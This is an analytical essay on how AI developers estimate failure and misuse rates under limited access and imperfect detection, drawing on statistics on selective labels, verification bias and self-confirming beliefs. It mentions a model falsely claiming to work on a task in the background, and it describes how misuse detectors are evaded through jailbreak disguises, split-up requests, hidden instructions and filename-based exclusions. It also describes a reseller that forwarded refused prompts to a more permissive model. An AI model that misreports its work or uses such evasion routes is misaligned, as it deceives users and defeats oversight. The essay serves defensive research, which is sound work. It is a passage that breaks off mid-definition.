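# How AI developers' estimates of their models' failure and misuse rates are shaped by what they observe

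## Failure rates, misuse rates and the evidence developers see

Companies that train large AI models, such as OpenAI (GPT) and Anthropic (Claude), choose how widely to release each one. They may keep a model inside the company, offer it to selected customers or the general public, or release it as files that anyone can download. The choice rests partly on estimates of how often the model will fail in ordinary use and how often people will use it to do harm. Much of the evidence for both estimates comes from watching people use models. The decision about access therefore also determines what the developer can learn next, and a company that admits only people it trusts will learn mainly about those people.

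Anthropic's handling of one model in 2026 shows the difficulty. In April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names the eleven outside launch partners with access, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In September Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described malicious operations that the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them had used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved a Mythos-class model or Claude Fable, a more widely available relative with extra safeguards, and that case was illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's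 outputs without permission).

It is unclear what this near-absence implies about the general public. Perhaps the strongest models are hard to misuse, or perhaps banks and software companies don't attack hospitals. The newest models were also available for only part of the period, and some misuse may have escaped notice. The threat report doesn't show which explanation is right, and it can't be used to estimate a misuse rate, because Anthropic chose its cases for being notable and novel and says they are not typical misuse.

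### What the two rates count

The failure rate is the share of a model's uses in which it misbehaves although the user meant no harm. For example, the model may falsely claim to be working on a task in the background, one of the misbehaviours that *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tracks in real ChatGPT traffic. The misuse rate is the share of uses in which someone deliberately gets harmful help from the model.

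The user's intention separates misuse from legitimate use, but a developer has to infer that intention from text, and sometimes it can't. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* reports that Anthropic disclosed work by state-supported scientists that could contribute to biological weapons, and conceded that it could not know for certain what the research was ultimately for.

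Failure and misuse rates don't measure severity. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and a rate covers only the probability. A misuse rate of one success in 100,000 conversations is the same whether that success involves a phishing email or a pathogen.

"Share of uses" is also vague unless a use is defined, since it could mean a message, a conversation or a user over some period. When OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), an account of changes meant to help users in distress, the German news site heise online relayed two of the company's estimates in its report *ChatGPT*. About 0.07% of weekly active users showed signs of a problem such as psychosis or mania, compared with about 0.01% of messages,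 a sevenfold difference that comes from the unit alone. The Decoder calculated that 0.07% of roughly 800 million weekly users is about 560,000 people a week, though OpenAI called its estimates rough.

Both percentages measure only how often a bad answer would matter. A failure rate also depends on how often the model answered badly on those occasions. According to heise online, GPT-5 responded as OpenAI wanted in 27% of such conversations before the update and in 92% after it, so the share of bad answers fell from 73% to 8%. Multiplying 73% by 0.01% would not give the old failure rate per message, because the 73% is a share of conversations and the 0.01% is a share of messages.

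Converting a failure rate per conversation into a rate per user requires assumptions. Assuming failures are independent, if a model fails in a fraction *p* of conversations and a user has *n* conversations a week, the chance that the user meets at least one failure that week is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With one failure per 10,000 conversations and 20 conversations a week, about one user in 500 meets a failure each week. In practice, failures are not independent. OpenAI has written that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken over long ones, so the people who talk to the model longest face more risk than an average suggests. Counting by message can also miss cases, because signs of danger can, as OpenAI wrote in a later post, be spread across several messages or buried in ordinary talk.

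### Whose rate it is

A failure or misuse rate is also specific to a population of users. The limited-access rate is the rate among people the developer has admitted to the model, and the wide-access rate is what the rate would be if the model were open to the general public. A developer can measure the limited-access rate very precisely and still be badly wrong about the wide-access rate.

Some invented figures make this plain. Suppose that vetted users misuse a model in 0.1 of every 100,000 conversations, and that people like them would account for 1% of the conversations on a public service. If everyone else would misuse it at 1 per 100,000, the wide-access rate is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 1, or about 1 per 100,000. If everyone else would misuse it at 10 per 100,000, the wide-access rate is about 10. The developer's records from vetted users look exactly the same in both worlds, and a further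 million vetted conversations would not tell them apart. (Statisticians speak of selective labels where an earlier decision determines which cases have a recorded outcome.)

Failure rates, like misuse rates, depend on who is using the model. A bank's security engineers will mostly ask for help with code and seldom with a personal crisis, so a developer who observes only them will learn little about how the model handles such crises.

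### Attempts and successes

The misuse rate is how often people try to get harmful help multiplied by how often those attempts succeed. If there are 20 attempts per 100,000 conversations and 5% of them succeed, the misuse rate is 1 per 100,000 conversations.

The split matters because vetting who gets access mainly lowers the number of attempts, while safeguards such as refusals and blocking lower the share that succeed. Developers tend to relax these safeguards for people they have vetted. Anthropic now offers qualifying security professionals what it calls "reduced blocking classifiers", which are programs that screen requests but stop fewer of them. For the original Mythos partners, these programs monitored for misuse without blocking anything, according to a third-party summary of the model's documentation that is also called *Project Glasswing*.

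So the hypothetical vetted users above may have reached their misuse rate of 0.1 per 100,000 by making 0.2 attempts per 100,000, half of which worked. Suppose the model were opened to a public that makes 20 attempts per 100,000. The misuse rate would be 1 per 100,000 with the public service's safeguards, which let 5% of attempts through, and 10 per 100,000 with the partners' lighter safeguards, which let half through. A misuse rate for wide access is therefore well defined only when the safeguards are specified. Anthropic applies different safeguards to the same model in its own product line. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, and that Fable's additional safeguards allow the company to share it more broadly.

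Developers often have a better count of attempts than of successes. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested programs that monitor AI agents for signs of misuse, using simulated records of agents carrying out harmful tasks. These monitors flagged a large share of users whose harmful request the model was about to decline. Real traffic may differ from simulated records, but a developer who counts every flag as successful misuse would overestimate misuse, possibly by a lot.

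The misuse rate also depends on whether developers count requests or attackers. In Best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets through. If the 300th is the first to work, the success rate is about 0.3% counted by request and 100% counted by attacker.

### What each level of access lets a developer observe

Brammer (2023), in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, distinguished seven levels of access, from fully closed models to fully open ones, and concluded that the risk of malicious use rises as access becomes more open. This conclusion is hard to dispute, though it is based on a working group, interviews and a survey rather than counted cases. What the developer can observe changes differently across the levels, and four of them are enough to show this.

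Internal use is the narrowest form of deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. The developer can in principle record everything its employees do with the model, though outsiders see almost none of it. But there are few employees, they could lose their jobs for misusing the model, and the internal version may have different safeguards and permissions from the one customers get.

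When a developer limits access to vetted partners, it knows who the users are but may know little about what they do. Many businesses have bought access under zero data retention, which means the developer keeps neither prompts nor answers after processing a request. Anthropic suspended this arrangement for Mythos-class models from 9 June 2026 and began keeping their traffic for 30 days, reasoning that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Its staff still cannot read these conversations by default, and a small group of approved reviewers can open them only in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags them.

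Regulated businesses found this hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which the customer keeps the records in its own cloud storage, Anthropic's automated systems search them for patterns, and the flags go to the customer, whose staff decide whether the misuse was real. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the product entered public beta on 24 November. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which OpenAI's staff receive the category and severity of an alert but none of the content, unless the customer chooses to share it. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw the arrangement from particular customers, after written notice, when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. These schemes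 may improve detection across many requests without improving the developer's own knowledge of confirmed cases.

A developer sees the widest range of use when it offers a model to the public with safeguards. The users include people whom no vetting process would admit, and their prompts still pass through the developer's servers. Anthropic already retained inputs and outputs on its consumer plans before the June change.

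Downloadable weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) open a model to the widest population of users. People run it on their own computers, where they can strip out its safeguards, and the developer has no logs of what they do. Weights can also become available this way without the developer choosing to release them. In February 2023 Meta began granting researchers access to its LLaMA model case by case, and Brammer recounts that the weights leaked online a week later.

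### Sources of evidence and their gaps

A developer pieces its estimates together from several kinds of evidence:

- Logs hold what users typed and what the model answered, but not what anybody did with the answer afterwards.
- Automated classifiers, which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes as standard for frontier models, can miss a harmful project whose separate requests all look innocent.
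- User reports can bring failures to light, but they miss most misuse, because a person who wanted harmful help and got it has no reason to complain.
- Threat investigations follow particular actors in depth and miss whoever never aroused suspicion. They can reach beyond the developer's own service, as when Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of other companies' tools along with Google's Gemini.
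- Tests before release, among them red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model fail or assist harm), miss whatever the testers did not think of, and they cannot show how many people would try.

According to Hindustan Times, one of Anthropic's biology cases involved several of these gaps. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed looking for mutations that make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade human immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a reseller that served dozens of life-science researchers in a country where the company offers no service. The reseller used a zero-retention channel to hide the content, and when Claude refused a prompt, it automatically passed the prompt to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts. The operator returned under new identities within days, and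 within weeks Claude was helping to edit write-ups of the same work.

This case would be hard to express as a rate because one customer represented dozens of people. Some requests that Anthropic logged as refusals may have succeeded on another developer's model. The ban also took accounts out of the count while the people using them remained.

### Three stages of evidence about malicious use

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides evidence on malicious use into plausibility (whether a system can do a given malicious task at all), performance (how well it does the task) and observed use (whether people in fact use the system for it).

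At the plausibility stage, a single success is enough to show that a misuse is plausible, and even a near miss may count, since later improvements could close the gap. The usual method is red-teaming, which has the great advantage that it can be done without releasing the model. A negative result is hard to trust, though, because a better prompt or an added software tool might have produced the dangerous answer that testers failed to get. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem.

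Performance concerns whether a bad actor would find the system worth using. Researchers use benchmarks, experiments and comparisons with existing tools to assess this. In one field experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, Kreps and Kriner sent 7,132 US state legislators letters, some written by people and some by a language model, and the legislators answered the model's letters only a few percent less often. The comparison with existing tools is easy to leave out. In a 2023 exercise that drew policymakers' attention, MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The exercise did not test whether a search engine would have worked as well, and later studies that made such comparisons found less clear-cut results.

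Observed use is what people do with a system once they have it. Goldstein and Sastry divide it into the application, the actor and the frequency, which includes the misuse rate. Earlier expectations can be wrong about all three. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide from the police.

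Developers can monitor the use of hosted models directly, but journalists and open-source investigators have to track the use of models with downloadable weights. Both groups see an incomplete record because malicious users hide their activity. If the cases they miss differ systematically from the ones they detect, their analysis is biased, and more data of the same kind may not fix this. Use of one model may also not predict use of the next, since people who ignored the earlier model may adopt a more capable one.

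Developers can study internally how plausible a failure or misuse is and how well a model performs, but they can't observe how people use the model until they give them access. A developer that has given access only to vetted users must use tests, older models and judgement to estimate how often failures or misuse would occur among everyone else.

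## What limited access and imperfect detection leave unobserved

A developer that admits only vetted users has no record of how other people would use its model. Its record of misuse by its own users is also imperfect, because its detectors miss some harmful conversations and flag some harmless ones. Courts, banks and hospitals have similar gaps in their evidence, and statisticians have worked out which of these gaps more data can fill.

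### Outcomes that depend on an earlier decision

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made very small loans and wanted to know whether software could judge applications. The company had repayment records only for the loans its loan officers had approved. D'Amour could therefore check whether the borrower defaulted when the software would have refused a loan that an officer approved, but had no repayment record to check when the software would have approved a loan that an officer refused. The company could learn whether it should be stricter, but had no direct way to learn whether it could afford to be more lenient.

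Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. Bail is another example. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never finds out what the defendant would have done if released. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) formalize the problem in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. Let *Y* = 1 if the bad outcome occurs, let *X* be everything on file about the person, and let *D* = 1 if the decision allowed the outcome to be seen. We want to know P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the chance of a bad outcome for a person with a given file, but the records give P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1), the chance for a person with that file whom somebody had already decided to trust.

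An AI developer that vets its customers sees misuse only among those it admits, just as a lender sees defaults only among the borrowers it approves. The developer can learn from its records that it should have kept out some of the people it admitted, but it can't learn from them whether it could safely have admitted more.

### Why more data may not help

Suppose 1,000,000 people would use a model if it were public. The developer admits 10,000 of them, and two of those (0.02%) misuse it. Rates here count users, not conversations. Suppose also, for now, that the developer catches every case.

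Two is a small count, so chance may have affected it a lot. A 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate among vetted users runs from about 0.002% to 0.07%. If the developer watched a million similarly vetted users and found 200 misusers, the interval would narrow to roughly 0.017% to 0.023%. This uncertainty is called sampling error, and it shrinks as data accumulate.

The developer did not admit the other 990,000 people, so it cannot tell from its records how many of them would misuse the model. Those records are equally consistent with a wide-access rate of 2 in 1,000,000 (0.0002%), if none of them would, and 990,002 in 1,000,000 (99.0002%), if all of them would. Statisticians call this a failure of identification, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would fit many different values of the quantity being estimated. The gap between the two bounds is 99 percentage points,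 the share of people the developer did not admit, and observing the same 10,000 users for longer would not narrow it.

Lenders can construct the same bounds. D'Amour explains how Ben-Michael and colleagues do this for software that has never made a live decision. They first assume that every borrower whom only the software would approve will default, and then assume that all of those borrowers will repay.

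Nobody thinks that 99% of the public would misuse a chatbot, so in practice a developer adds an assumption. Suppose it assumes that people outside would misuse the model at most 50 times as often as people inside, which means at most 1% of those outside would misuse it. Then there are at most 9,900 misusers outside and two inside, and the upper bound falls by a factor of 100, to about 0.99%, although the developer has observed nothing new. With a multiple of 5 the bound would be about 0.1%, and with a multiple of 500 about 9.9%. Because the bound depends almost entirely on the assumption, a developer that reports an upper limit of 1% on this basis is mostly reporting its opinion of how well its vetting separates safe people from dangerous ones.

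Multiplying by 50 also magnifies sampling error. Two cases in 10,000 are consistent with a true rate of 0.07% among vetted users, which would give an upper bound of about 3.5%.

The lower bound needs an opinion too. A figure of 0.0002% describes a world in which vetting turned away only saints. Assuming that outsiders misuse the model at least as often as insiders raises the lower bound to 0.02%, which still leaves a fifty-fold range. (Traffic that a developer leaves out of a study, as OpenAI left some out of its deployment simulation, creates a gap of the same kind.)

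### Repairs and the conditions they need

Statisticians have several standard methods for estimating what was not observed. Each replaces the crude bounds with a single figure or a narrower range, but depends on an assumption that vetting tends to violate.

Reweighting counts some of the admitted people more than once. If a developer admits one in ten applicants from universities, each admitted academic stands in for ten applicants. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) tested the method on simulated patients, using a diagnostic model that caught 75% of positive cases. The model appeared to catch 63% when they mostly revealed the outcomes of patients who were hard to classify, and 85% when they mostly revealed the outcomes of easy ones. Weighting each observed patient by the inverse of their chance of being observed gave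 75% both times. Corbin and colleagues knew those chances exactly because they had set them, whereas a developer would have to estimate them.

Reweighting requires that every kind of person have some chance of being admitted, because weights can't make up for a group that is missing from the data. It also requires that admission be unrelated to misuse among people with the same recorded information. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that the first condition is rarely reasonable under selective labels, because the decision-maker is trying to predict the outcome that then goes unrecorded. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail, so there may be no released defendants to represent them.

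A small but nonzero chance of admission may still leave the estimate useless. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) points out that reweighting becomes unstable when decisions follow a sharp threshold, as when doctors test only patients with certain symptoms. Suppose a developer admits ten of 100,000 anonymous hobbyists. Each represents 10,000 people, so if one of the ten misuses the model, the estimated misuse rate for a public of one million rises by one percentage point.

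Extrapolation fits a statistical model to people whose outcomes were observed and applies it to people whose outcomes were not. Lenders have long done this for refused applicants, and they call it reject inference. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) use it on credit-scoring data in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*. They state that it requires that no unrecorded factor affect both the decision and the outcome, once the recorded information is taken into account. If loan officers turn away applicants who seem evasive in an interview, and evasive applicants default more often, a model fitted without data from the interviews will underestimate the default rate among the people refused.

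Extrapolation can do worse than miss by a bit. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram whether a patient would need a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, using only patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test. The measure of success was how often a model ranked a patient with the bad outcome above one without it, where guessing scores 0.5. Among tested patients the models scored between 0.740 and 0.770. Among untested patients they scored between 0.381 and 0.478, so they tended to rank the safer patients as more at risk. (Nobody knew which untested patients had blocked arteries, so Schubert and colleagues judged the models on serious cardiac events within 30 days, an imperfect substitute.)

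They suggest the reversal occurs because a patient with a normal-looking electrocardiogram usually gets the invasive test only if something else worries the doctor, such as severe symptoms. Among tested patients, a normal-looking trace is therefore associated with disease it can't reveal, and a model can learn to treat it as a bad sign. Selective access to AI could distort misuse estimates in a similar way. Suppose a developer admits people without an employer only when a trusted colleague vouches for them. Those people might misuse the AI less than corporate users do, and a predictive model fitted to the records would then rate everyone without an employer as safe.

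Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed another repair, which uses disagreement among decision-makers. Suppose a bank assigns applicants to loan officers at random. A strict officer approves 50 out of every 100, and two of those default. A lenient officer approves 80, and eight default. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, the 30 extra borrowers include six defaulters, a rate of 20%, and the bank has learned something about people its strict officer would have refused. D'Amour warns, though, that nobody sees both officers decide the same case, so the overlap between the two groups is unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues address this by pooling both officers' records into bounds that are tighter than those from either officer alone. The bank still can't observe whether the 20 applicants whom even the lenient officer refuses would default, so if it approved everybody, the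 default rate could be anywhere from 8% to 28%.

A developer could copy this design by randomly assigning applications to reviewers of differing strictness. It would learn about borderline applicants but nothing about people whom every reviewer turns away, who may account for most of the serious misuse.

Vetting on intent weakens all of these repairs, because reviewers try to exclude the people whose behaviour the developer would need to see. If they succeed, the people they admit are safer than their files suggest, and a misuse estimate built from those files will be too low. As a partial remedy, De-Arteaga and colleagues propose treating experts' predictions as outcomes where the experts agree almost unanimously. That may be sensible for a judge's clearest cases, but an AI developer would have to count everyone whom reviewers consistently refuse as a misuser, including people they refuse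 only for lacking a corporate address.

The methods that D'Amour describes also assume that a person's outcome depends only on the decision in that person's own case, not on how anyone reached it or on what happened to others. Both parts of this assumption look doubtful for AI models. A user who has given their name and employer may behave better than the same person would with an anonymous account. When a model is public, people share ways around its safeguards, so one person's success at misuse depends on how many others have access.

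Failure rates measured under limited access are easier to correct than misuse rates. A developer chooses customers for their trustworthiness and seldom for how often the model will fail on their tasks, so admission and failure may well be unrelated once the type of work is accounted for. The developer could then reasonably reweight data from bank engineers and hospital staff to estimate the failure rate among a wider population of professional users. Reweighting still can't estimate the rate for teenagers in distress if the developer has admitted none.

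A developer can avoid guessing who got access and why by admitting a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. Corbin and colleagues tested a similar method in simulations of hospital software that advises doctors against ordering a blood test when the result is predictable. Because cancelled tests have no results, the software soon looked worse than it was, by up to 20% on their measure of accuracy. They corrected this by withholding a small random share of the alerts, 5% in one set of simulations, and giving the resulting tests extra weight. Only chance then separated the observed cases from the others, and the corrected estimates matched the true values. For blood tests, this method means a few unnecessary blood draws, but for a model that can break into hospital computers, the risk may be unacceptable.

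### What detectors miss among admitted users

So far we have assumed that the developer knows exactly which of its own users misused the model. In practice, it usually has a detector that flags suspicious conversations and people who check some of the flags. Medical screening works in a similar way. Doctors screen many patients with a cheap test and confirm the result with an expensive or unpleasant one, such as a biopsy, mainly when the cheap test is positive. If they then judge the cheap test using only the patients who had both tests, their estimate of its accuracy is distorted. This is called verification bias, and Begg and Greenes proposed a correction for it in 1983.

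Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a worked example of 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%, and correctly cleared 35 of 60 healthy patients, a specificity of 58%.

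Begg and Greenes's correction assumes that patients with the same scan result were equally likely to be ill whether or not they had a biopsy. Two-thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans were ill, which implies about 67 ill patients among all 100 with abnormal scans. One-eighth of the biopsied patients with normal scans were ill, which implies 50 among all 400 with normal scans. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cases, a sensitivity of 57%, and its corrected specificity is 91%. Before the correction, it had looked sensitive but rather unspecific.

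The correction is valid only if nothing but the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. A few patients can also change the result substantially. The corrected sensitivity would have been 100% if none of the 40 checked patients with normal scans had been ill, 87% if one had, and 77% if two had. Cronin and Vickers simulated larger screening studies of 5,000 people, a tenth of whom were verified, and found that verification bias could leave such a study only about as precise as a fully verified study of 100 people.

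Misuse monitoring resembles a screening programme that follows up few negative results. Under access rules like Anthropic's, reviewers mostly read flagged conversations, so a developer has to estimate how many cases its detector missed from the few unflagged conversations that someone reads. Finding no misuse in those few does not show that the detector catches every case.

### From flags to an estimated rate

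If a developer knows a detector's sensitivity and specificity, it can work back from the share of conversations flagged to the share that are truly harmful. Flags come from harmful conversations that the detector catches and harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that epidemiologists call the Rogan-Gladen correction:

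true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a detector with 99.9% specificity flags 0.15% of conversations, or 1,500 in a million, about 1,000 of the flags are false alarms and about 500 are real. If the detector's sensitivity is 60%, meaning it catches 60% of all misuse, the true rate is about 0.083%. If its sensitivity is 20%, the true rate is about 0.25%, three times as high, even though the number of flags is the same.

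When misuse is rare, the estimate is even more sensitive to small errors in specificity. If specificity is 99.85% instead of 99.9%, false alarms account for all 1,500 flags and the estimated rate is zero. If it is 99.8%, the formula gives a negative rate, which means that chance or a wrong input has distorted the result.

Careful review of random samples can settle part of this uncertainty. About one unflagged conversation in 3,000 contains misuse the detector missed if its sensitivity is 60%, and about one in 500 if its sensitivity is 20%. A reviewer who reads 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations would therefore find an average of one missed case at 60% sensitivity and six at 20%, and could usually tell which sensitivity was correct. Reviewing a random sample of flags would likewise show how many are false. This works only if reviewers can recognise misuse, and a single conversation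 may not reveal what the work is for, as with the chikungunya grant application. Reviewers also need permission to read conversations of people nobody suspects, and the new arrangements with business customers largely rule that out.

The formula also assumes that sensitivity is the same in the developer's traffic as in the setting where it was measured. More skilled attackers lower it, and a change in what people ask for can too, because detectors catch some kinds of misuse much more often than others.

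### What studies of misuse detectors found

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested five specialised products for screening requests to AI models. They also tested general models, such as GPT-4, by asking them whether a request was harmful. The test set had 990 plainly worded prompts, some harmful and some not, and more than 5,000 versions disguised by jailbreaks (techniques for getting past safeguards). GPT-4 did best overall, catching about 87% of harmful requests, disguised or not, and wrongly flagging 1.5% of harmless ones. LLM Guard, one of the specialised products, caught around 80% of the disguised requests but almost none of the plain ones. In nine of the eleven categories of harm, it flagged no plain requests. Mariaccia and colleagues infer that products like this react to the look of a known jailbreak and largely ignore what the person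 is asking for.

Sensitivity also varied by subject. GPT-4 detected every plain request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but only 30% of plain requests in a category covering expert advice. A developer that measured the detector's sensitivity on weapons requests and applied it to all misuse would underestimate the total amount of misuse.

False alarms would cause at least as much trouble. A false-positive rate of 1.5% means a specificity of 98.5%. In a million conversations of which 0.083% are harmful, such a detector would flag roughly 730 harmful conversations and 15,000 innocent ones. Mariaccia and colleagues give a margin of 0.8 percentage points for the 1.5% rate. That margin is nearly ten times the misuse rate in the example, so applying the Rogan-Gladen formula to these figures could not recover the misuse rate.

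The detectors that large developers run may be much better than those tested, and the general models in the test are now old. But Mariaccia and colleagues had no access to in-house systems such as Anthropic's, and they knew of no public, general evaluation of them. They also tested only single messages, not long conversations or the models' answers.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* covers longer exchanges, scoring 17 set-ups of monitoring programs on about 6,200 simulated records of AI agents at work. In some records, a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, and in others, a hostile instruction is hidden in an email or web page that the agent reads. Monitors that judged the agent's actions separated harmful from harmless records well, scoring 0.95 and 0.99 on the two kinds of attack, where 0.5 is guessing. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation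 scored only 0.52 on hidden instructions.

These are good results for action-based monitors, but all the monitors were poor at flagging split-up requests at the right moment, between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harm. The study also measures how much monitors catch while allowing them to flag up to 10% of harmless records. That is reasonable for comparing monitors, but at that level a million harmless sessions could produce 100,000 false flags. According to the paper, benchmark results probably overstate real safety, because actual attackers can devise attacks that a test set doesn't include.

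### How detection rules lose coverage

Even an accurate measurement of sensitivity can go out of date, because people keep adjusting detectors, usually to reduce false alarms. An analyst who keeps seeing the same harmless activity tells the system to ignore it, and each exclusion may be sensible on its own.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, tracked such exclusions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks in computer logs. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later. One edit, to a rule that detects the theft of passwords from a Windows computer's memory, consisted of a single added line that makes the rule ignore one more Windows program.

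Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because people review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion stops the alert that might have led someone to review the exclusion. This is plausible, though their data don't test it directly. They found no sign that maintainers revisited exclusions sooner when a rule was the only one covering a particular attack method. However, only 71 exclusions belonged to such rules, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

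An attacker could exploit 64.1% of the exclusions based on a file's location or name just by choosing the right filename, without special privileges. Similarly, if a developer stopped flagging requests that contain the name of a popular hacking exercise, attackers could include that name in their own requests to avoid being flagged.

AI developers' misuse detectors may narrow like this, but that is a conjecture. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied security logs, in a shared public collection rather than inside a company, and their method for spotting exclusions agreed well but not perfectly with labels that one of them assigned by hand. If misuse detectors do narrow, developers would tend to underestimate misuse. The detector above has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99.9%, and the true misuse rate is 0.083%. If new exclusions halved its false alarms but also cut its sensitivity to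 40%, the share of conversations flagged would fall from 0.15% to about 0.083%. The developer would notice fewer false alarms and update its figure for specificity, but it would have no reason to revise sensitivity, because nobody sees the cases that the detector now misses. The Rogan-Gladen formula would then give a misuse rate of about 0.056%, a third lower than before, although the true rate had not changed. A developer that relaxed its checks in response would be acting on a self-confirming belief, one that leads to actions whose observed results never contradict it.

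### Blocked requests

When a safeguard blocks a harmful-looking request, the developer knows that somebody made the request but not what would have happened without the block. The model might have refused anyway, or given a wrong answer. The person might have been a student or a novelist, or might have meant harm but lacked the skill to carry it out. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* similarly points out that an attacker's message to an agent does no damage until the agent acts on it. In one of its simulated records, an agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. If a monitor had intervened at message 25, it would have prevented the theft, but the log would not have shown whether anybody would have fallen for the email.

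In computer security, attempted attacks can far outnumber successful ones. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite measurements by Yang and colleagues at a real security operations centre, which received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 27% of the alerts were attack attempts that compromised nothing, and 0.01% were successful attacks. Another 49% correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business reason. Counting each attempt as a success would have overestimated the number of successful attacks by a factor of more than 2,000.

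Counting blocked requests as harmless creates the opposite error. Chang and Wiens describe medical datasets in which untested patients count as healthy, so groups that doctors seldom test look healthier than they are. A blocked request should count as zero towards the misuse rate with the block in place. But if the developer wants to know the rate under lighter safeguards, such as those trusted partners often get, that zero is misleading because the block produced it.

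Hospitals face the same problem. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients whose lives were in danger after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, doctors withdrew or limited life support, or the patient had another fatal complication, so nobody could observe whether the patient would have recovered with continued treatment. Researchers have often recorded such deaths as failures to recover. A model trained on those records largely learns to predict when doctors give up on treatment, so its predictions are a poor guide to which patients could have survived.

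For each of these patients, Shen and colleagues instead used three to five experts' estimates of the chance of recovery had treatment continued. They treat these estimates as informed opinion, not as the truth. Models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well could still give quite different probabilities for the others, and bringing a model's estimates closer to the experts' generally made it less accurate on the known cases.

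Unlike the doctors, a developer can run a blocked request privately and read what the model would have answered. Specialists could then judge how much the answer would have helped someone trying to do harm. They would still have to guess whether the person who sent the request would have used the answer, and no later observation could show whether they were right.

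## How a belief can confirm itself when feedback is partial

A gap in a developer's evidence does lasting damage only if the developer keeps acting in ways that leave it unfilled. Economists have studied when a false belief can persist because it leads people to act in ways that keep them from seeing the evidence against it, even if they reason correctly from what they do see.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

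In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of choices that no player sees a reason to change. In the best-known kind, Nash equilibrium, every player chooses the best option given correct beliefs about what the others would do. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines a weaker kind. Each player still does what is best given its beliefs, but those beliefs have to be correct only about the course that play actually takes. They may be wrong about what would follow a move that nobody makes. However often the players repeat the game, they see nothing that contradicts their beliefs.

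Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, give an example from monetary policy. A policymaker thinks that low inflation would cause high unemployment, and so keeps inflation high. Unemployment turns out low, just as the policymaker expected. It would have been equally low with low inflation, but the policymaker never tries that. (As history this is too simple. Sargent, Williams and Zha, whose work the example simplifies, argue that a fixed mistake of this kind can't explain why American inflation rose in the 1970s and fell in the 1980s, and that a model in which policymakers gradually corrected themselves does better.)

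For a player with strategy *s* and belief *μ*, the definition has two conditions:

- *s* gives the highest expected payoff if *μ* is right.
- *μ* is correct at every point in the game that play reaches.

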